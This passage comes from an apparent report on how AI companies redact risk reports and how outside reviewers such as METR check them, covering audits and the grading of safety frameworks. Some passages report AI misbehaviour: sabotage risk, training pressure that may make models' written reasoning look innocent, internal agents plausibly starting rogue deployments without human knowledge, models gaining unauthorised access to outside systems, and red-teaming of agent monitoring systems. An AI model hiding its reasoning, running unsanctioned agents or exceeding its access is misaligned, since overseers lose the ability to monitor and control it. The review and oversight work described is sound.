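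Swire similarly used economics to argue that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society, and that government agencies have strong incentives to do the same because they face no market pressure. Giving everything to a regulator would therefore move some of the excessive secrecy from companies to government.

AI companies sometimes make it hard to dispel the suspicion that they withhold information to protect their profits, because they don't separate commercial reasons from safety reasons. Stelling and colleagues quote a framework in which the company says it may share information with governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk, subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". This phrase doesn't make clear whether the company would be protecting the public or its profits.

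A company can have both a self-interested reason and a good reason for secrecy. The design of a filter may be useful to both competitors and attackers, and the danger is the same whatever the company's motive. Companies also have their own interest in security, since a theft of weights would seriously harm them. Swire later treated the two motives as separate questions, asking whether secrecy improves security and whether it helps a company win in the market, as Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes.

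Fear of competitors is a poor reason to withhold information from a regulator, but security can be a better one, because every additional person with access is another possible source of a leak. Gomez and colleagues find that giving even a company's internal auditors access to technical information, such as logs and code, can improve the assurance they provide but also increases the risk of exposing that information.

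Readers can use the four questions to spot some weak arguments for secrecy. A company has a poor case for withholding a failure rate on security grounds if any customer could estimate that rate by trial. It also has a poor case for hiding a flaw it repaired everywhere a year ago, unless the method of exploiting it would still work on other companies' models. But if the company says the flaw is still open, readers can't check that themselves, so someone independent has to do it for them.

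## How are sensitive reports redacted, and who checks?

In 2025 Anthropic let METR, an outside organization, check the redactions in its pilot report on sabotage risk. Anthropic gave METR both the full text and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the exercise as practice for duties the company might later have under its own policy. This review is still the best-documented case of redaction by an AI company.

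### The 2025 pilot

A small team at METR received the draft on 20 August 2025, with the proposed cuts and replacement wording. Anthropic asked the team to judge the cuts on four points:

- Scope: what kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
- Justification: does the reviewer agree with the reasons the company gives in public?
- Balance: are the cuts a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
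- Materiality: do any of the cuts bear on a point where the reviewer disagrees with the report?

The materiality test is separate because a company can have a good reason for a cut that removes the very fact in dispute.

The cuts were fairly small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had got. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse or protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that everything removed fit one of these reasons, and thought that publishing it would have done little for safety or transparency, or even caused some harm.

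METR did ask for one change. It had relied on Anthropic's evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than the earlier Sonnet 3.7, and that Opus 4.1 was not dramatically more capable than Opus 4. Anthropic had removed this evidence, so METR recommended that Anthropic summarise it. The final version stated that Anthropic had given METR some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, and an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure that treats better training methods as if they were extra computing power.

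METR thought Anthropic was right to keep the estimate and the details themselves private, even though these were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment. Readers now knew what kind of evidence was missing and that METR, an outside reviewer, had seen it. But METR had no direct way to verify the estimate, so readers could not assume it had been confirmed.

### Why mark each cut?

Anthropic marked every cut where it occurred. If a company instead put a single notice at the front of a 100-page report saying that it had removed some sensitive material, a reader who found a thin argument on page 60 could not tell whether the evidence was weak or missing. With marks in the text, readers can tell the difference and can treat the unmarked pages as complete. But the marks are only useful if the company has marked every cut. Readers can't check this, but METR could, and it confirmed that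 the public version showed the cuts accurately.

Readers also learn more from an outside reviewer's statement about the redactions than from the company's own assurance, since any company would call its cuts harmless. When redaction is easy, a careless company gets the benefit of the doubt. A reviewer who has read both the full and redacted versions can take that away, provided the reviewer is free to publish an unfavourable verdict.

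Anthropic read METR's review before publication because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement. They had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check it for confidential information but would not need to approve the conclusions. Anthropic made no changes.

A reviewer who checked only the redactions would have missed one of the errors in the report. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, and had interviewed only one employee to check them by the time it published its review.

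### From five cuts to most of the evidence

Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five cuts, each with a footnote. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same four tests to them. Anthropic had labelled four of the cuts as intellectual property. One of these contained no intellectual property, although the reviewers agreed that it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", and the reviewers would have added operational security. They accepted that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, but thought that part of one could be published with little harm.

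The labels matter because the state laws let a company cut trade secrets from the documents they require, but not merely commercially sensitive information. Anthropic allows itself broader redactions in its voluntary risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists legal obligations, intellectual property (including "other confidential business information"), public safety and personal privacy as grounds, and the list is explicitly incomplete.

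METR published two versions of its March review because Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft comments. One covers the report of 11 February and the other covers the revision of 3 March. METR (2026) recommends the first because it covers the report as METR originally received it. Publishing both lets readers see which problems Anthropic fixed in response to criticism. Both versions contain the same findings about the redactions.

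Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not assess whether the answers belonged in the report. In these answers, Anthropic said that its tests of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the true score was probably lower than the published one. It also said that an automated scan for bad incentives in its training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them. The public knows both facts because METR put them in its review. Redaction marks would not have shown that they were missing from the report, because a company doesn't have to mark information it never included.

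Anthropic had the right to veto publication of this review. A veto can make published reviews look better than the work behind them, because readers never see the ones the company blocked. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people could have asked why if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact reviews but not block them.

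| Published | Anthropic's rights over METR's text | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review before publication | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about training |
| October 2026 | Redaction and veto | No redactions; minor edits after feedback |
| November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Removed most of the key evidence |

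*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. For the November work, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data and staff interviews. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

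Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

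That is a better argument than the usual one for protecting trade secrets, because rivals' progress is part of the danger. It also suits the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and readers can't separate the two motives. METR says in a statement, reposted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some cuts hard to describe without revealing the information they protected.

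Some parts of the report lost more than others. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that Anthropic had cut the analysis of bottlenecks, the factors that might slow AI research. Readers learned that METR had found no major obstacle to further progress over the next year and had little confidence in this finding. But they could not examine the reasoning on the question that would matter most to a forecast.

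### When must an outsider review a redacted report?

Anthropic has written the four tests into its policy, so every full external review now has to cover them. A full review is required only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Redactions count as significant if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust considers them so. The Trust has a degree of independence, but the others are responsible for the report or for the company. Employees who have read the full version can also object.

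The November findings make the threshold condition a practical concern. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic already seemed to have passed the part of the threshold about dramatically accelerating AI progress. If Anthropic reached the same conclusion, a heavily redacted risk report would need a full review.

The rules have changed several times since version 3.0 introduced regular risk reports in February 2026. According to Anthropic's change log, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power on 29 April to request a review of any report and to approve the reviewer. These reviews can be private, so the public might not learn the results. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, requires Anthropic to disclose each cut in the public version, which the company says it was already doing. It also narrowed access inside the company. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled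 to the full report. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, and the rest get a lightly redacted copy.

Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. Anthropic is not allowed to withhold a passage from them merely because it is sensitive. It sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board, and hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board considers the report. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that reviews may come too late to affect decisions, and asked why a company would ever not want a review.

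### Different readers, different versions

A company can practise layered disclosure, giving each kind of reader as much information as that reader needs and can keep safe. METR suggested something similar in a preliminary paper of June 2025, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* According to the summary *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR was concerned that disclosure might help competitors and discourage developers from looking for risks. Its options therefore included sharing information with government bodies, outside researchers or through trusted intermediaries.

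| Layer | What its readers can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Whether the company's later conduct fits its stated conclusions | How it reached them and what it left out |
| Redacted text | Whether the visible argument makes sense, and where evidence is missing | Whether the missing evidence supports the argument |
| Regulator's copy | Whether the full evidence supports the conclusions | Whether the evidence is accurate, unless officials can inspect records |
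| Auditor's on-site access | Whether logs, systems and staff accounts match the text | Anything that the company hides well or the auditor doesn't think to ask about |

On-site access can reveal problems that no document contains. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, METR reported that March. But each additional reader of sensitive material is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

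Consider how an invented company might describe the protection of its model weights. The public version could read:

> Two employees must approve any copy of a model that leaves our secure systems. We limit how much data can leave those systems, so that copying a whole model would take more than a month. In a test this spring, outside experts copied part of a model by a route that the limit did not cover. We have closed that route. [Passage removed.]
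>
> *Redaction note: We removed the size of the limit, details of the test and a weakness that we are still fixing, because they could help someone steal a model.*

The regulator would receive the figures and the unfixed weakness:

> Two employees must approve any copy of a model that leaves our secure systems. Copying our 2,000-gigabyte model would take 50 days at the limit of 40 gigabytes a day. In March, outside experts copied 15% of it in three days through a backup service that the limit did not cover. We closed that route on 2 April. A second backup service still has no limit, and we will add one by 30 June.

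The auditor would see the same text with the names of the services, and could visit the company to look at approval records, the testers' report and the systems themselves:

> The uncovered service was Backup A, and Backup B still has no limit. The approval log for copies is on the security team's server. The testers' full report and the settings of both services can be inspected on site.

Suppose the auditor picks 20 copies from the log and finds that one had only a single approval. The regulator could not have discovered this from its version, because the paragraph accurately describes the rule. The auditor could safely publish that 19 of the 20 sampled copies had both approvals.

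Under the same four tests, a reviewer would probably accept the removal of the unfixed weakness. On balance, though, the company should restore the 15% figure, because "part of a model" could mean 1% or 90%, and the figure is of little use to a thief once the company has closed the route.

The unfixed weakness is also material because it contradicts the claim that theft would take more than a month. The testers copied 300 gigabytes in three days, and at that speed a thief using the second backup service could take the whole model in 20 days. The claim is wrong until the company fixes the service. The reviewer can say publicly that a redacted passage undermines the claim, without revealing where the weakness is. The company should then correct the claim, even if it had a legitimate reason to redact the passage.

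### How could anyone detect over-redaction?

A company redacts too much when it removes more than its stated reasons require. The number of cuts is a poor measure of this, because removing one sentence that shows the main weakness in an argument can hide more than removing 20 server names, which may be of no interest to the public.

A reviewer with both the redacted and unredacted versions can judge each cut, but should also compare the overall impressions the two versions give. METR did this with the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR had also seen other internal data, so the cuts may not explain the whole difference, but someone with only the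 public report could not have discovered it.

Reviewers may also let questionable redactions pass. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the assessors admitted that they had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but KSL notes that METR's research depends on companies giving it access to models and free use of them. This dependence adds to the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described to California senators.

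Clearer standards would help people who can see only the public version. If every company had to report the same items about a test, such as who took part and how the testers scored the answers, a missing item would be obvious even without a redaction mark. METR staff contributed to one such standard, STREAM, which currently covers only tests related to chemical and biological weapons, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

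Bad redactions can also be discovered later. A company could publish a redacted passage about a security flaw once it has fixed the flaw everywhere, and readers could then compare the passage with the original reason for cutting it. The state laws already require companies to keep redacted material for five years, but they don't require anyone to publish it afterward. An auditor could also examine a random sample of old redactions and report how many still needed to be secret.

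As an additional check on the August report, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and asked it to assess the report's honesty. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news story, the model's review found the report mostly candid, but criticized one section as more reassuring than the full record justified and the report as a whole for omitting the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

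An AI reviewer can read far more internal material than a visiting team, and can look for omissions as well as redactions. But it is not independent, because Anthropic trained the model and provided the documents, and the report was partly about whether the model could be trusted. Its criticism is therefore more informative than its praise. Even so, readers learned that an important incident was missing without learning what had happened.

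## What have published outside reviews of AI companies shown?

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports four times in 2026. Each time it accepted that the risk was low or very low but criticised part of the company's case. The review it published on 8 May is the clearest example of how a company can reach a believable conclusion on poor evidence.

### A survey of 16 employees

In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The fear is that a model able to do researchers' work could speed up AI or weapons development beyond anyone's control. Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work could not rule this out because Opus 4.6 scored too well on them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its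 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same option as people who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low. The wording may also have influenced answers, because the label above the question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

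Five of the 16 participants first chose a different answer. Anthropic sent those five follow-up messages, and four then settled on the lowest option. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR thought it more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not answered. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

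Readers of the model's system card could learn that five people had changed or clarified their answers, but METR learned about the missing answer only because Anthropic told it privately. Anthropic had made no specific redactions for METR to assess in this part of the report, so nothing there was marked as missing.

METR also found two gaps in the reasoning. Anthropic had considered only full automation, but a model could speed up AI research enormously by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that models would automate AI research before other fields, such as biology, and so treated it as an early warning for them. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

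METR graded the reasoning separately from the conclusion. These are its verdicts on four of the main claims:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
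| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR could accept the third claim while doubting the second because it had other evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. If METR had seen only Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. METR (2026) used the same reasoning about sabotage in March, writing that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

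This kind of evidence arrives too late to help a company decide whether to release a model. The public can't supply it at all for a model that stays inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report covers one such model, Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than the released Mythos 5.

### What changed afterwards

METR showed Anthropic a draft of its review, then prepared a second version that assumed Anthropic would make two corrections to its report. The first was to say that one person had never directly answered the question. The second was to describe the software improvements as "modest", a word the survey had used and the report had left out. METR promised a further review if the final changes affected its opinion, and its list of publications doesn't include one.

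Those corrections made Anthropic's account of the survey more accurate, but they did not make the survey itself more informative. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%". It also recommended that Anthropic report measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently its training methods use computing power.

By the autumn, Anthropic was publishing a measurement as well as staff opinion. It estimated in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model that its progress had become 1.7 times faster, Infobae reports. In November, METR estimated that the pace, counting unreleased models, was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, staff had estimated that the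 latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave those answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and one person's speed is a poor guide to a whole company's.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. This disagreement matters more than the one in May, because crossing a threshold is supposed to change what a company does.

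The reviews also lag behind the models. METR received the supporting material for its May review on 6 March and published it two months later. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the review did not apply.

### One report on four companies

METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. METR assessed all four over the same period so that the timing would not depend on model releases. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

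METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report from what they approved. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

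The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR considers these terms an improvement on earlier agreements, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval.

Until a participating company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without METR telling the public. A company that disliked where the work was heading could therefore leave unnoticed, which could make the whole industry look better than it is. If five companies started and the one with the worst safeguards dropped out, readers would see a report on four fairly careful companies and not know that a fifth had taken part. METR names Amazon as another company with which it has piloted risk assessments. That may well have been separate work, but under this rule readers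 can't tell.

Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves. METR marked a removal only if it judged the fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that companies removed a number of interesting supporting details without a note. Unmarked passages in METR's report may therefore be incomplete, whereas Anthropic's practice is to mark every cut in its own risk reports.

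METR openly says that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and contested few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution, but without comparisons, readers learn about the industry and not which company to worry about. That is a real drawback, since naming companies can push them to improve, as it seems to have done with face-analysis software.

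METR stands by its conclusions, and the four companies might not have taken part on stricter terms. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026 but had not published one as of early December. Its autumn publications on companies' internal safety each covered one company. In October, for example, an employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR.

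Companies can also discover problems while preparing material for an outsider. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to be offline, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident in a set that its search had missed (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

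### Who decides what the public reads?

OpenAI invites outsiders to test its models before release and summarises many of the results in its system cards. It also lets testers publish their own accounts, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company first reviews and approves them for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on o1 both went through this process.

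OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with testers, which is unusual. One requires a tester to get written approval before publishing, and defines confidential information to include unreleased models, their outputs, and the terms of the agreement. A tester who found something alarming in an unreleased model would therefore need OpenAI's permission to quote the output. Another excerpt lets researchers publish results from the public version of a model without approval, and ends most confidentiality after two years, although trade secrets stay protected.

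A company with the right to approve publication can correct testers' mistakes, but it can also get its way when it and the testers disagree in good faith about what a result means. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. The *Frontier Risk Report* came close to this. Anthropic's agreement with METR for the May review did not, because it let Anthropic veto the whole document. Anthropic didn't use that right or its right to make redactions.

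OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the result.

OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, is a better example of how to publish criticism. OpenAI had trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders could afford to repeat this, so OpenAI asked them to criticise its methods instead. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers could judge its reasons for themselves.

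Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out, according to Mowshowitz, who thought it should at least request one next time. METR reviewed two sections in the autumn. Jurkovic and colleagues called the October review, which covered the section on misaligned models, "relatively lightweight." METR has not listed a review of the section on biological and chemical weapons, and says it lacks the expertise to judge automation in that field.

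### What a reader needs to know about a review

A published review is only useful to people who can tell how much to trust it. If an outside body reports that a model could not help plan an attack, that result is much stronger evidence if experts spent two months testing a version without safeguards than if they spent two days testing the ordinary product and kept running into its filters.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts to draw up a six-part list of what evaluation reports should disclose. They then checked 20 frontier-model reports from 2023 to early 2025 against this list. Some of the reports came from outside testers and others from the developers.

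| Heading | What the reader learns | Reports that gave it, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| | Their background | 3 |
| What | The scope of the evaluation | 20, at least briefly |
| | When the result stops being valid | 0 |
| How | The procedure | 20, at least briefly |
| Access | The version of the model, time and computing power available | 7 |
| Integrity | How the company chose the evaluators, conflicts of interest, contract terms | 3 |
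| Review | Whether anyone checked the work before publication | 4 |
| | How the public can send corrections | 5 |

Every report described the test, but most left out the circumstances that would help a reader interpret it. Three reports disclosed details about integrity, but these were mostly the terms for people hired to provide a human comparison, not the terms for the evaluators.

No report stated when its result would stop applying, even though a company can retrain a model or change its filters a week after an evaluation. A tester could easily add a sentence such as "this result does not apply if the company retrains the model or gives it new tools". Without such a sentence, a company can keep citing the test after the product has changed.

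The counts measure disclosure, so a report could score well by stating that no one had checked it. They are also nearly two years old, and METR's recent reviews do better. The May review gives its dates, lists the non-public material METR saw, explains Anthropic's right of veto, and limits its verdict to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR discloses on its website that it is funded mainly by donations, has a small contract with the EU's AI Office, and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

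Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure is limited because readers can't verify what an evaluator says about its own access and independence any more easily than they can verify the test. The experts they interviewed said people mostly judge evaluators by reputation. That works while everyone in the field knows the few organisations involved, but it will work less well if dozens of new firms start selling audits.

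### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine AI companies' confidential evidence and publish a conclusion, roughly as they already do with corporate accounts. They think uncertainty about safety can put people off useful systems and also lead them to adopt dangerous ones.

They want audits of whole companies because a model can pass every test while its developer leaves the weights poorly guarded or lets managers overrule safety staff. Auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would keep checking after the first report because its conclusions can become misleading within days. Anyone moving between an audit firm and an AI company, in either direction, would first observe a cooling-off period.

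Audits can vary widely in depth, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that readers can use to judge how much each audit can establish. For example, if a company claims that only 40 employees can copy its best model, readers could use an audit's level to judge how well it can establish that claim.

- AAL-1 is an audit of a particular system over a limited time, and relies heavily on information from the company. The auditor might compare the company's list of 40 names with the access settings it is shown. The paper recommends this level for frontier AI in general.
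- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and takes in the company as a whole. By interviewing engineers, the auditor might learn that several contractors share one of the 40 accounts. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
- AAL-3 takes still less for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. The auditor might collect the access records itself, and find a backup copy of the model that the company had forgotten to mention.
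- AAL-4 is continuous, and thorough enough to rule out significant deception. It would have to work even if managers had doctored the records before the auditor arrived.

The top two levels still cannot be reached. METR's May review relied on documents and answers that Anthropic supplied, which puts it near the bottom of the scale. METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic had much deeper access and looks closer to AAL-2, although it focused on the speed of research. Anthropic has since committed to "embedded" outside evaluators, who are supposed to get more access than the reviewers of its August misalignment section had.

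Publishing an audit's assurance level would discourage companies from presenting a brief check as proof that nothing is wrong. It could also mislead, because an AAL-2 audit might establish very reliably that a company follows weak rules. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs good standards and does not replace regulation. They also come from several organisations that would have more work if companies adopted the idea, among them METR, Apollo Research and the certification company UL Solutions. That is no reason to reject their argument, but it is a reason to consider conflicts of interest when reading the paper, as one would with an audit.

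### Who could do the audits?

Illinois will require large developers to hire a compliance auditor every year from 2028, so the supply of auditors is now a practical problem. TechNet, a lobbying group for technology executives, objected in May 2026 that the state was asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" with no national standards or certification to guide them. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the House 110 to 0.

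Others doubted that such auditors exist. Bramwell (2026) wrote in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law "describes a profession that does not exist".

Both sides have a point, because the audit combines two kinds of work. An accounting firm can establish from a company's own documents and records whether the company reviewed its framework on time, published the changes and gave its safety officer real authority. This requires no national AI standard. It is harder to decide whether the company kept a promise of "adequate" safeguards or "appropriate" testing, because experts still disagree about what adequate testing looks like. TechNet is right that an auditor judging such a promise would be setting the standard while applying it. Lawmakers could fix this by writing standards, which would also give companies less freedom to choose vague words.

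Accounting firms could bring in the technical knowledge they lack through subcontracting or consortia, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. But technical specialists are scarce. METR spent 11 weeks on essentially one subject at one company, even with unusually good access. A compliance audit is less demanding than original research, but several large developers will need one every year, and these audits will cover biology, cybersecurity and corporate governance as well as AI.

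Funding may be less of an obstacle than staffing. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it refuses payment from AI companies, and the Illinois law has developers hire their own auditors, so METR would have to do the work unpaid or change its rule. Firms that accept the fees will have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors did under the old system. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors, and for standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

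## How good are the published frameworks?

Auditors in Illinois will have to check whether a company follows its risk framework, but not whether the framework is any good. Researchers and campaigners have tried to fill that gap by grading the frameworks. Anthropic came first in both main assessments, with 34% in one and a B- in the other. Knowing why the marks differ helps readers judge how far to trust either one.

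### From a rubric to ratings

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a way to grade frameworks when only four companies had published one. They hoped that public grades would show companies where their frameworks were weak and give them a reason to compete. They also wanted regulators to get some practice, in case the law came to rely on frameworks, as it now does. Their seven criteria fall under three questions:

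- Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? Graders look at the evidence behind the company's choices and at whether it allows for uncertainty.
- Will the company follow it? This depends on how hard the promises are to keep, how likely the company is to keep them, and whether the staff responsible have enough power.
- Can outsiders confirm the answers? They need to understand the framework, and someone outside the company has to scrutinise it.

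Graders mark each criterion from A to F, using 21 more specific indicators. One indicator is a clear causal path from the company's tests and safeguards to lower risk. An A leaves room for only marginal improvement. Copying the best existing framework isn't enough to earn an A, because even the best might be inadequate. Alaga and colleagues say an ideal framework might forbid training frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe.

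"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" does not grade any real companies. It suggests that others could do so by surveying independent experts, by running audits with confidential access, or by using a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their grades. It also predicts several problems that later graders ran into. The criteria call for judgement, so experts will disagree. Six grades can be hard to tell apart, and treating all criteria equally makes little sense if some matter more. A company might also not learn from a bad grade what to change.

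SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published its first ratings soon afterwards. TIME reported in October 2024 that Anthropic scored highest of the six companies, with 2.2 out of 5, and xAI scored zero. Those ratings drew on research papers and system cards as well as frameworks. By July 2025, SaferAI was scoring the frameworks against 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The study by Stelling and colleagues describes that method in full.

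### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a risk management model that draws on aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. They scored each of the twelve published frameworks on all 65 criteria. The criteria fall under four dimensions, from finding risks to governance, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total score. Within each dimension, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

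A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for barely acknowledging it, 25% for addressing it partially and 50% for decent information with important gaps. Scores of 75%, 90% and 100% are for increasingly thorough treatment. A commitment worded "we may" scores lower than one worded "we will". Two researchers shared the initial scoring and two others reviewed every score. For each score, the team published the relevant quotations, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, which together run to more than 100,000 words. This lets a company that disagrees with its result find the exact judgement it disputes.

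Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, followed by Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Judging how large they are and how much is acceptable | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
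| Reducing them | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Anthropic leads because of its governance score. On the other three dimensions alone, OpenAI would lead with about 33% to Anthropic's 29%, and G42 would fall from third to fifth. Weighting the dimensions equally is reasonable, but so are other weightings, and a lead of one percentage point means very little.

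Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, which assessed the frameworks, helped write G42's. A framework should do well when assessed by an organization that helped write it, so G42's result needs particular care. G42 received the highest mark of any company for having a risk committee of managers and for committing to outside audits. Those marks may well be right, and anyone can check them against the published quotations.

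### What is the peer ceiling?

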